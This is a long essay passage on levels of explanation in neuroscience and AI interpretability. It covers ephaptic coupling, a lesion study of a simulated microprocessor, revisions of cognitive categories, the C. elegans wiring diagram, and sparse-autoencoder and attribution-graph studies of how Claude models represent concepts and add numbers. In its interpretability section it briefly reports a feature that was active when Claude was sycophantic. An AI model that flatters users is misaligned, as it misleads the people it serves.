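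Suppose neuron *A* signals to neuron *B* across a synapse. The two interact, so they are on the same level. But neurons can also influence each other by ephaptic coupling, in which an electromagnetic field produced by a group of neurons changes the firing of another neuron. Suppose *A* belongs to a group that produces a field *E*, and *E* affects *B*. Dewhurst and Isaac place *E* above *A* because the field depends on what the whole group does. *E* also interacts with *B*, so those two are on the same level. *A* is therefore below *B*, even though their interaction across the synapse puts them on the same level.

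Dewhurst and Isaac also state the problem formally. Let *F*ₓ be everything that *x* helps to make up or that helps to make up *x*, directly or through intermediate steps. Let [*x*] be everything linked to *x* by a chain of relevant interactions. Local hierarchy realism requires that, for every *x*,

*F*ₓ ∩ [*x*] = ∅,

so nothing can be in both sets. In the example, *A* is in *F*_E because it helps to make up the field. It is also in [*E*], because *E* interacts with *B* and *B* interacts with *A*. The condition therefore fails.

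The example works only if ephaptic coupling helps healthy brains compute, which is disputed. Dewhurst and Isaac cite a 2019 study by Chiang and colleagues, who cut hippocampal tissue so that chemical synapses could not carry signals across the cut. Slow waves of activity still spread across it, and in a computer model, the electric field accounted for this. This is evidence that a field can carry activity through tissue, but not that an animal uses it to remember anything.

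If ephaptic coupling only causes faults, as it does in the facial pain disorder trigeminal neuralgia, the two hierarchies belong to different phenomena and do not conflict. Dewhurst and Isaac compare this to a surgeon talking to a patient while removing a tumour from the patient's brain. The surgeon's and patient's brains are on the same level in the conversation but on very different levels in the operation. These descriptions don't contradict each other, because the conversation and the cutting affect the patient's speech in functionally different ways.

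Craver could accept most of this. He already denies that being at the same level matters for mechanisms, and his definition does not put *A* below *B*, since *A*'s firing is not part of *B*'s. The example mainly counts against the rule that causes never cross levels, a rule that the voltage across a cell membrane had already made doubtful. But it also shows that a researcher who starts from neurons could either treat *A* and *B* as neighbours in a circuit or group *A* with the other neurons that produce the field. These groupings would give a psychologist different candidates for the parts that carry out the tasks in her analysis.

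### A processor whose hierarchy is known

If neuroscientists fail to find the parts that psychologists propose, the brain may not have them, or the methods may have missed them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested common neuroscience methods on a system whose parts engineers already know. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and Atari games consoles. The processor has circuits that decode instructions, registers that hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit whose adders are built from transistors.

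The simulation reproduced all 3,510 transistors that the original imaging of the chip had identified, and Jonas and Kording could record from every one of them. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. In a version of a brain lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game. They report that 1,565 of these lesions had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

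A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that it had *Donkey Kong* transistors. In fact, the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that are not specific to any game. The other methods also found patterns, but none recovered the hierarchy:

| Method | What Jonas and Kording found | What they knew about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
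| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relation for a few transistors | The five they displayed have no direct role in setting that brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble those of brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, which stores results, but in *Pitfall* the accumulator does not influence the registers | The influence runs both ways |
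| Reduce all the activity to six underlying signals | Some of these match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | The matches are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too quickly from a chip to a brain. Brains do far more in parallel, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The experiments also covered only the start of each game. The lesions would have been more informative if the researchers could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Even without knowing that the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them if they had suspected they were there.

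The study still shows that these methods can miss a real hierarchy and can wrongly suggest specialised parts, such as transistors dedicated to *Donkey Kong*.

Some of the trouble arose because the researchers divided the chip's behaviour into games. Every game uses many of the same operations, so the chip's parts can match operations such as adding and storing, but not individual games. Psychologists may have made a similar mistake if capacities such as memory and attention also share many of their operations.

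### Changing the list of capacities

If the two kinds of analysis don't match, neuroscientists could revise the list of psychological categories, which philosophers call a cognitive ontology. In *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Burnston (2022) asks whether familiar categories such as perception, emotion, memory and attention correspond to distinct mechanisms in the brain, or whether we should revise or abandon them.

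One reason for revision is that the same brain region often takes part in very different tasks, which Anderson calls neural reuse. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* started with seven regions that are more active when people deceive than when they are honest. It then searched a database of experiments for other tasks that activate these regions unusually often, and found 14 kinds. The strongest association was with reward for the left insula, with judging pain for the right insula, and with finger tapping or pressing buttons for the left superior frontal gyrus.

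Calling these regions the brain's lying system would be a mistake. But a region involved in many tasks could still have a single function, just as an adder in a processor performs the same operation in every game. The region might, for example, compare two signals, whether they concern money or pain. The evidence counts against naming a region after the task researchers happened to study, but it leaves open whether a better label exists.

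Researchers have tried to use computers to find better categories. In *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (2021), Beam, Potts and colleagues combined the texts of published brain-imaging papers with the locations of brain activity they reported. They analysed more than 18,000 papers with language-processing and machine-learning software, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence.

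An early version of the framework had six domains, each pairing a circuit of brain structures with a set of mental functions. Some of these domains were missing from the leading expert framework in neuroscience, and others combined functions in new ways. Beam and colleagues then tested the framework on papers they had set aside, where its links between brain structures and mental functions held up better than those in leading frameworks from neuroscience and psychiatry.

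In *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, Quah, Jo and colleagues tested the Research Domain Criteria, a widely used set of categories for research on mental disorders, against 84 maps of brain activity from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. They developed alternative models from 37 of the maps and kept the other 47 for testing. These models fitted brain activity better than the existing categories did.

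These results show that some established categories fit the brain less well than they could. They don't show that the new categories describe mechanisms, since a group of regions can be active together without doing a single job. Beam and colleagues also started partly from existing concepts, because they took mental functions from the words of published papers. Their method can therefore regroup concepts that researchers already use, but it cannot find a property *P* that nobody has written about.

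Psychologists' categories have also had some success without such a thorough revision. ACT-R, a theory that psychologists use to build computer models of particular tasks, divides the mind into modules. A model predicts when each module will be busy, so researchers can look for brain regions whose activity follows the same pattern. In *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition*, Borst, Nijboer and colleagues (2015) mapped five modules this way and tested the mapping on two new datasets. It did at least as well as an earlier mapping based on the literature.

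This is some evidence that analyses starting from behaviour and from neurons can meet, at least for five modules. But a region may be active at the same times as a module without performing its function, just as the transistors' activity tracked the brightness of pixels. The method would also miss any unit that does not correspond to a module psychologists have already proposed.

### A circle of tasks, capacities and mechanisms

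To revise psychological categories until they match the brain, researchers must know when two mechanisms are the same. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) argue in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* that researchers cannot learn this from the brain alone.

The first difficulty is knowing whether a task measures the capacity that researchers use it to study. In one version of the stop-signal task, a volunteer presses a key whenever a face appears, unless a signal tells her to stop. Psychologists measure response inhibition by estimating how quickly she can cancel the action. They also use the Simon task, in which something on the right of a screen may call for a response with the left hand. People are usually slower then, supposedly because they must suppress a response on the right. But the Simon task may instead measure how people choose between responses. Francken and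 colleagues call this the operationalisation problem. We cannot observe the capacity directly, so we need some other reason to think that both tasks measure it.

One possible reason to assign two tasks to the same capacity is that they use the same neural mechanism. In 2009, McDermott and colleagues found that remembering a list of words and recalling one's childhood activate partly different brain regions. Researchers could take this as grounds for dividing memory into two capacities. But no two brains are exactly alike, and even one brain changes from moment to moment, so researchers have to decide which differences matter.

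Theories of vision provide an example of the abstraction problem. People's expectations help them make out an unclear picture. Higher brain areas might suppress signals that match the expectation, so that only the errors get through, or they might strengthen the expected picture so that it wins over its rivals. These count as one mechanism when described coarsely, as using expectations to clear up noise, but as two when described in more detail, and nothing in the brain determines which description to use.

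Researchers also have to decide where a mechanism ends, which is the boundary problem. An electromagnet needs a power supply, and we can count that supply either as part of the magnet or as a background condition. Similarly, if expectations strengthen one picture, the rival pictures could be either parts of the mechanism or only what it works on.

In practice, neuroscientists settle such questions by asking what is relevant to the capacity they want to explain. But they turned to mechanisms because they were unsure what that capacity was. They use tasks to identify capacities, capacities to identify mechanisms, and mechanisms to decide which tasks measure the same capacity.

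Francken and colleagues do not think this circle is vicious, because researchers can return to the start with better tasks. To test the two accounts of expectation, Kok and colleagues trained volunteers to associate sounds with striped patterns, so that a sound could make them expect a pattern. Their 2012 results favour strengthening over suppression for now. People studying temperature progressed in a similar way, starting with how hot things felt and developing instruments and theories that eventually led them well beyond those feelings.

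The comparison is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that revisions will lead to a single answer. Francken and colleagues admit that scientists might reach a stable set of tasks, capacities and mechanisms that is better only than the nearest alternatives. They also leave open whether a science could have more than one stable set. If it could, the analyses that start from behaviour and from neurons might meet in several ways, each with its own list of capacities.

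Francken (2025), in *How to build a cognitive ontology*, proposes to sort capacities mainly by systematically comparing tasks. She expects the resulting concepts to be narrower and more dependent on context. Instead of a single capacity to remember, there might be one capacity for recalling word lists and another for recalling episodes from childhood. Each might divide step by step into tasks that particular groups of neurons carry out. Lycan's continuous descent from capacities to neurons would then hold for each of these narrower capacities, but not for memory as a whole.

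## What does an explanation lose when a level is missing?

An explanation of even a narrow capacity, such as recalling a word list, may be missing a level between psychology and neurons. Researchers may not have discovered the level yet. They may know about it and leave it out, or stop above it because people in their field aren't interested in going further. There may also be no level there to discover. What the explanation loses depends on which of these is true.

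### Levels that nobody has found yet

Machamer and colleagues use the term "schema" for an abstract description of a type of mechanism that scientists can fill in with known parts and activities. Their example is James Watson's diagram of how cells make proteins, which in its simplest form is

DNA → RNA → protein.

Watson's diagram leaves out nearly all the detail, but biologists know what happens at each arrow and can add as much detail as a question requires. For example, they can predict the order of the amino acids in a protein from the order of the bases in the stretch of DNA that encodes it. A schema can also be abstract without being general. Retroviruses follow the schema RNA → DNA → RNA → protein, which is no more detailed than Watson's but covers far fewer cases.

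A mechanism sketch, by contrast, has gaps that nobody can fill yet. In 1953, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis that showed how cells supply energy and activate amino acids, and where they assemble the protein. It had no step for putting the amino acids in the right order. The sketch still supported some predictions, for example that a cell without energy would stop making proteins. It also showed biologists what kind of activity to look for. They first considered shapes that fit together, and later found that the ordering depends mainly on weak hydrogen bonds.

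Zamecnik's gap is easy to see once someone asks about order, but Craver warns in *When mechanistic models explain* that words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide a gap. Suppose a neuroscientist says that the hippocampus encodes the position of a hidden platform. We learn that something in the hippocampus changes during training and later helps the rat to search, but not which cells change, how their activity corresponds to a place, or what uses that activity. Craver thinks such filler terms are harmless if everyone treats them as placeholders, or if someone can replace them with a known mechanism, as biologists can for "coding" in DNA. The danger is that people forget the word is a placeholder and think they understand the process.

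A model with no gaps can still describe the wrong mechanism. For example, a complete account of Cummins's repeated adder would describe the wrong mechanism if someone used it to explain the machine that works digit by digit. In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf therefore separates the question of how complete a model is from the question of whether it describes the actual mechanism.

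A model can also predict a great deal while leaving out the mechanism. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical signal in a squid's giant nerve fibre. One of them gives the sodium current as

*I* = *g*(*V* − *E*),

where *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *g* is how easily sodium crosses it, and *E* is the voltage at which as much sodium leaves the cell as enters. *E* depends on how much sodium there is on each side:

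*E* = (*RT*/*F*) ln([sodium outside]/[sodium inside]).

At room temperature, *RT*/*F* is about 25 millivolts. If an experimenter halves the sodium outside the fibre, *E* falls by 25 × ln 2, or about 17 millivolts. The signal's peak comes close to *E*, so it should fall too. She can predict this without knowing that sodium channels exist.

Hodgkin and Huxley also had equations for how *g* changes with voltage and time, but they insisted that they had not explained these changes. Their model could not predict what would happen if someone altered one of the charges on the channel's helix, because the model did not include the helix. Craver uses such predictions to measure what an explanation loses when it omits a mechanism. A good explanation lets us predict what would happen under many conditions, including those in which the usual regularity fails.

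He illustrates this loss with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees, which had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. The tube had a small trap in its floor. Three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end farthest from the peanut. Povinelli then turned the tube over, so the trap was on top and could no longer catch anything, but these three kept using the far end. They had a reliable rule but apparently didn't understand why it worked, so they couldn't tell when they no longer needed it.

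### From a molecule straight to behaviour

The philosopher John Bickle thinks that neuroscientists can often leave levels they already know about out of an explanation. In 2003, he described a practice he called ruthless reduction, in which experimenters change a molecule in an animal's neurons and then test the animal on a task that stands for a cognitive function such as memory. Ideas about circuits or information processing may help them find the right molecule. Once they have found it, they explain the behaviour directly by the molecule's activity and the anatomy connecting the affected neurons to the muscles.

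In two of the first experiments of this kind, in 1992, Alcino Silva and colleagues deleted the gene for one form of the enzyme calmodulin kinase II in mice. The deletion impaired both long-term potentiation in slices of the hippocampus and the mice's learning in a water maze.

Such direct tests are valuable because evidence for each separate step can't guarantee that a molecule affects a behaviour. The main objection is that they show that the molecule matters but not how. The mice without NMDA receptors, for example, might have a poor map or might choose badly between memories.

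Bickle has since changed his position. In *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism*, written with André de Sousa and Silva, he acknowledges that studying single molecules can miss important components. They now picture an organism as three concentric circles, with molecular pathways in the centre, cells and networks around them, and the behaving animal on the outside. Causes connect things in any of the circles, and Bickle and his colleagues see no need to divide those things into levels.

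Their main example is an experiment by Shen and colleagues, including de Sousa and Silva, on how mice link memories. A mouse explored one box, A, for ten minutes, and a different box, B, hours or days later. Two days after that, it received a mild shock in B. Mice that had visited the two boxes five hours apart later froze as much in A as in B, although they had never been shocked in A. Mice that had visited them seven days apart froze only in B. Neither group froze much in an unfamiliar box, so they were not simply afraid of all boxes.

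Shen and colleagues thought this happened because neurons that store one memory stay easily excitable for a while, which makes them more likely to help store the next. They proposed that a receptor called CCR5 ends this period by making the neurons less excitable, and tested the idea in several ways:

- Activating the receptor shortly before the visit to B prevented mice from linking boxes that they had visited five hours apart.
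- Mice without the receptor linked boxes that they had visited seven days apart.
- Tiny microscopes on the mice's heads recorded more than 300 neurons per animal. In mice without the receptor, memories formed further apart in time still shared many neurons.
- Middle-aged mice normally fail to link memories even five hours apart. Maraviroc, an HIV drug that blocks the receptor, restored this ability.

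A researcher who knew only that blocking CCR5 extends memory linking would already have a reason to test maraviroc in people. But the neurons that the two memories share help explain why the drug works. Suppose each memory uses 60 of 300 neurons. By chance, the second memory would reuse about 12 of the first memory's neurons. If those 60 neurons were twice as likely as the others to join the second memory, it would reuse about 20. Anything else that made these neurons more excitable should then strengthen the link too, even if it did not affect CCR5.

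Bickle, de Sousa and Silva suggest a further experiment, in which researchers would reduce the activity of certain neurons in mice without CCR5 so that the two memories no longer shared many neurons. The mice would presumably fail to link the memories. A simple rule connecting CCR5 to behaviour predicts that they would link them, because it leaves out shared neurons.

The three use this case to argue that we don't need a higher-level cause that overrides a lower-level one, since both manipulations are ordinary causes within one animal. That seems right, but the experiment works only if researchers know about the neurons that connect the receptor to the behaviour. It is therefore a much better argument for dropping the word "level" than for leaving out what happens between molecules and behaviour. Bechtel (2007), in *Reducing psychology while maintaining its autonomy via mechanistic explanations*,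 argues that researchers must discover how parts are organised and cannot simply derive it from what they know about the parts. Studying the chemistry of a single receptor, for example, would not reveal how many neurons two memories share.

### Where to stop

Every explanation by parts stops at some lowest level, which varies by field. Machamer and colleagues call this bottoming out. In 1999, molecular neurobiologists usually stopped at large molecules, small molecules and ions. They accepted as basic such activities as turning and fitting together, attracting and bonding, diffusing, and conducting electrical impulses. They rarely asked how quantum mechanics accounts for chemical bonds, although Machamer and colleagues allow that some problem might require it. Accepted stopping points also change over time. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers explained things mainly by shape and motion,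 and later scientists added chemical, electrical and energetic activities.

This describes where scientists stop but gives no reason for stopping there. Franklin-Hall presses the point with a neuron that releases transmitter when other neurons' transmitter reaches it. She gives four descriptions that could all be true:

| What the description mentions | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Channels open, sodium enters, the change in voltage spreads, calcium enters, and transmitter is released | Nothing, since this is the textbook explanation |
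| The membrane vibrates slightly whenever transmitter binds to it, and release follows | The vibration accompanies the release but does not cause it |
| The neuron consists of four large chunks, and each changes the state of the next | The division into quarters is arbitrary |
| Huge numbers of atoms interact according to physical laws | It has far too much detail |

Mechanists want to reject the last three, but Franklin-Hall thinks they have no adequate rule for doing so. Quarter-neurons pass a version of Craver's mutual manipulability test, because changing the state of one quarter can change whether the neuron releases transmitter, and exposing the neuron to transmitter changes the state of each quarter.

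The atoms raise what she calls the stop problem. Mechanists think we explain a neuron better when we stop treating it as a black box and describe its parts. If so, describing the parts of those parts should apparently be better still, and so on down to fundamental physics. Mechanists who want to stop one level down have to say what we gain by stopping there, or at least why we lose nothing. They also have to say what counts as one level down, which is difficult without a way to tell real components from arbitrary pieces.

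Franklin-Hall thinks the most promising reply is one that Craver adopted from Woodward's work on causal explanation, though she criticises it elsewhere. On this view, an explanation should include the details that make a difference to the phenomenon and leave out the rest. Suppose that a nerve ending releases transmitter whenever at least 100 of its 1,000 calcium channels open. It makes no difference which ones open or what path each calcium ion takes, so we can explain a particular release by saying that enough channels opened. The channels' amino acids do matter if we ask why a mutation stops the channels from opening.

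This is a good reason to leave out most of the atoms, but not the quarter-neurons, because their states also make a difference. A mechanist could say that describing channels is better because it lets us answer more questions, such as what a drug that blocks sodium channels would do, but describing every atom would let us answer even more. The most defensible rule is probably to include only enough detail to answer the questions at hand. Under that rule, where to stop depends on the question, so there is no single level at which neuroscience should stop.

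Bechtel proposes a more definite rule in *Reductionistic Explanations of Cognitive Information Processing* (2022; included in Strappini, Couch and colleagues' 2024 collection, *Evidence for reductionist or anti-reductionist approaches of mental processing*). He thinks an explanation should stop at the level where the specific kinds of work done by the parts explain the phenomenon's features. He argues that this level is chemistry for information processing in the brain, although many researchers stop at neurons that act like electrical switches.

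He accepts that the switch model roughly fits transmitters such as glutamate, which open ion channels at a synapse. The model fits other chemical signals much less well. Neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules, can spread far beyond a synapse and affect any cell with the right receptor. They often change a cell's metabolism, and sometimes which genes it uses. Dopamine and serotonin can change how a circuit processes information without changing its connections. Many neurons also release several transmitters together, and the combination can have effects that none of them has alone.

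These examples show that a wiring diagram can leave out something that makes a difference. It is less clear that explanations must always continue down to the chemical reactions. If a researcher knew how strongly and how quickly each signal changed each neuron's responses, she might be able to explain what the circuit does without describing how those signals are made. But she would need to describe the reactions to explain why a drug changes the circuit.

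### A worm with a nearly complete wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so researchers can use it to test how much a wiring diagram leaves out. Peixoto, in *celegansneural*, credits a widely available dataset of the connections between these neurons to a 1986 paper by White and colleagues. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the original reconstruction left a major gap in the nerve cord on the worm's underside. Researchers now have an almost complete map. If an explanation could stop at neurons and their connections, researchers should be able to use this map to predict how signals travel through the worm.

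Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested this in worms engineered so that their neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. They stimulated one neuron at a time with a pulse of light and recorded the other neurons in the head. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head. By their strict statistical standard, stimulating one neuron reliably affected the other in 1,310 of these pairs, or about 6 per cent.

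They compared the results with a computer model based on the wiring diagram. The model included indirect routes, where a signal reaches a neuron through several others, and used the worm's genes to estimate whether each connection excites or inhibits. The wiring partly predicted the results. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with a strong predicted response tended to have a stronger measured one.

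Overall, however, the predictions were poor. Randi and colleagues measured the agreement with

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared differences from the average response),

which is 1 for perfect predictions. The model's *R*² was below 0, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Letting the model adjust the strength and sign of each connection to fit the data helped, but the agreement was still poor. Some neurons also responded strongly although the wiring predicted almost no response.

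Part of the reason is that neurons can signal without a direct connection, by releasing molecules that drift to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts one way of releasing such molecules. These worms had a smaller proportion of effective connections, and the wiring diagram predicted their signals somewhat better. For example, stimulating the neuron RID activated three types of neuron with which it has no direct connection, and the mutation reduced or abolished their responses. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. The team searched for other cases and found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as signals between other pairs.

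The wiring diagram left out connections between neurons, which are at the level it was supposed to describe, so the missing piece was not simply a lower level. But researchers needed to know about molecules to recognise these connections, which supports Bechtel's view that chemistry matters. The missing connections do not explain the whole mismatch, because the predictions were still poor for the mutant worms. Wrong assumptions in the model could account for some of the mismatch. The engineered worms also moved at only about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and the experimenters immobilised them for the recordings. Drifting molecules may also matter less in larger brains, where they have further to travel.

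Researchers have begun to fill in what the wiring diagram leaves out. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) separately mapped signalling by neuropeptides. Knowledge of the molecular level is also incomplete. According to the University of Chicago's *First-ever cellular ‘blueprint’ for tiny C. elegans worm could hold big clues*, a recent study mapped interactions among 374 proteins outside the worm's cells, 159 of which were previously unknown. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

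Researchers have made progress from the top down in explaining how worms steer by smell. In a 2026 study that SoylentNews summarises from MIT's account, Talya Kramer, Steven Flavell and colleagues examined how worms turn towards smells they like and away from those they dislike. They traced the behaviour through about ten neurons, which detect the smell, plan the turn, switch the worm into reverse and carry out the turn. The activity of the neuron SAA predicted the direction of the turn. When the researchers removed the chemical tyramine from another neuron, both the sequence of activity and the steering were largely disrupted. An explanation of this steering therefore has to include the steps of the task, the neurons that carry them out and a chemical that coordinates them.

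Reproducing an animal's behaviour is weak evidence that a model includes the right levels. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The combined model walked very realistically but, as they intended, taught them nothing about either animal. The trained network filled the gap between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs with whatever made the walking look right, much as a word like "process" can fill a gap in a verbal explanation.

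### A gap that more levels might not fill

Some philosophers think one gap would remain however much neuroscientists discovered. In 1983, Joseph Levine argued that identifying pain with a certain kind of neural activity could explain why people pull their hands away from a hot stove, but not why pain feels the way it does. Once we know how the motion of molecules produces the effects of heat, nothing about heat seems left to explain, but the feeling of pain still seems unexplained after we identify the neural activity. If Levine is right, adding another level of mechanism would not help. Lycan replies that the gap is in how we represent pain, not in nature. Someone in pain represents her own state through introspection, using concepts that we cannot derive from a neuroscientist's description, even if both concern the same state. We should therefore expect a gap even if the neuroscientist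 has left nothing out. This reply weakens the argument that the gap shows there is something non-physical, but it doesn't explain why that neural activity feels like pain and not like something else. In either case, we could explain how someone recognises a face without first settling why seeing it feels as it does.

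## At what level do interpretability researchers explain a language model?

Neuroscientists are still filling in what the worm's wiring diagram leaves out, but researchers who study their own language model can read every connection from a file and record all its internal activity. Yet they find it hard to explain how the model adds two numbers. Their main problem is deciding what to treat as the model's parts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as using AI systems' internal mechanisms to explain what they do in terms people can understand.

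A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces one new token at a time. Most language models are transformers, networks that keep a long list of numbers for each token and update it in a series of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. Other layers use artificial neurons to work on each list separately. Researchers have tried to explain such networks with several kinds of unit:

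| Unit | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | The strength of one connection | A single number in the model's file |
| Neuron | Something that adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result | A neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of text |
| Feature | A pattern of activity that researchers take to represent one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| Circuit | Features and the causal links through which they produce an output | The steps from "36+59" to "95" |
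| Trait or attitude of the whole model | A disposition, belief or goal | A tendency to flatter, or the goal of winning a chess game |

### Why single neurons are poor units

A list of every weight and multiplication in a language model would be as hard to follow as Franklin-Hall's atom-by-atom description of a neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) note in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes.

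Neurons looked more promising, because some seemed to respond to one recognisable thing. But in a 2021 study that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT. They found a clear pattern, but it disappeared when they used a different collection of text.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call neurons polysemantic if they represent a mixture of unrelated concepts. One likely cause is superposition, where a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

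Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative, and has to represent three concepts. It could use these patterns:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The patterns are 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows from one point. The first neuron is active for all three concepts and the second for two, so neither represents a single concept. But the network can identify which concept is present by multiplying the neurons' activities by the numbers in each concept's pattern and adding the results. If only B is present, this gives 1 for B and −0.5 for both A and C. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the network can't detect any of them. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once. This is usually true of text, since any one passage is about very few of the things a model can represent.

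### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover such arrows from a model's activity. It converts the model's list of numbers into a much longer list, most of which are zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original from it. If *x* is the model's activity, the reconstruction is

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a fixed direction, like the arrows above, and each *a* gives how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. In the example, an autoencoder with three units could rewrite (−0.5, 0.87) as (0, 1, 0), meaning that only B is present.

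Chalmers describes the best-known application, by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024. They took activity from a middle layer of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, which Chalmers puts at somewhat more than 10,000 numbers per token. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have an understandable meaning, although Claude itself generated the interpretations. One unit became active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding direction in the model, Claude's responses kept returning to the bridge.

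The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore based on what activates the unit and on what the unit does. Chalmers points out that philosophers' theories of what mental states represent rely on the same two kinds of evidence. The label is approximate, since other bridges can activate the unit too.

A feature can also be something other than a concept. One unit was active when Claude was sycophantic, but a model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery. Chalmers suggests this unit may track a trait of the model, and other units may correspond to whole propositions, such as "this code is unsafe".

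### Is a feature a part of the network?

Psychological functions raised the same question. A part can be scattered, like the white blood cells of the immune system. But white blood cells are separate things, whereas one artificial neuron can belong to thousands of features. If a part must have its own neurons, most features are not parts. They look more like Johnson's psychological functions, which describe what many neurons do together.

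A less strict answer might be that something can contribute to what a system does without being a separate piece of it. A guitar string vibrates at several frequencies at once, and each vibration moves the whole string and contributes to the sound. A player who lightly touches the middle of the string stops some of these vibrations and leaves others. Researchers can similarly strengthen or suppress one feature without changing which neurons the model has. The separation is imperfect when directions overlap, which is why adding more of B in the example lowers the result for A and C.

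Craver's definition of levels fits this answer because it ranks activities rather than objects. A feature's activity can be a component of what the model does if it contributes to the result. Researchers can also identify the feature by its direction, which is a list of numbers, without defining it by the job it does. Experiments can therefore test the claim that a feature is a component. Whether an autoencoder finds the only possible set of features is a separate question.

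*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares features to the cells of an organism, but warns that cells are well defined while its notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A list of active features does not show how they produce an answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied how features do this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the original neurons. These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activity it receives, whereas a transcoder uses that activity to predict the neurons' output.

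For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph. Its nodes include the active features, and its arrows show how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the input of another. For example, a feature with activity 2 and a connection of strength 0.4 adds 0.8. They then removed the less influential nodes. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, but the graph explains only about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Finally, they grouped similar features by hand.

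The graph for "36+59=" has routes that run in parallel. These are the two that differ most:

| Stage | Rough route | Last-digit route |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | One number is near 57 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Combining them | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

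Ameisen and colleagues describe a third route of intermediate precision. The labels are approximate, but they show how the routes could work together. Consecutive numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so a rough total of 92 is enough to choose 95 over 85 or 105. Unlike someone who uses the school method, the model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the rough route supplies the tens.

The combining stage consists of what the researchers call lookup-table features, which recognise particular pairs of inputs. The model needs this stage because a single feature, which becomes active only if its inputs add up to more than a threshold, cannot directly detect whether two digits add up to 5. It would have to be active for both 1+4 and 2+3, so the inputs from those two sums would together exceed twice the threshold. But 1+3 and 2+4 have the same four inputs, paired differently, so at least one of them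 would also exceed the threshold and wrongly activate the feature. The model avoids this by recognising particular pairs first and then combining the results.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. When they reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, the rest of the last-digit route weakened, the rough route stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. We would get the same answer by keeping the tens and adding 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they instead reversed the features for the rough sizes of the numbers, the rough route weakened and the last-digit route did not.

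This is good evidence that the model has two routes that can fail separately. A similar result would have supported dividing the phonological loop into a store and inner speech. But the researchers can't yet predict exactly what a damaged route will do. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made the model answer 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but it answered 91.

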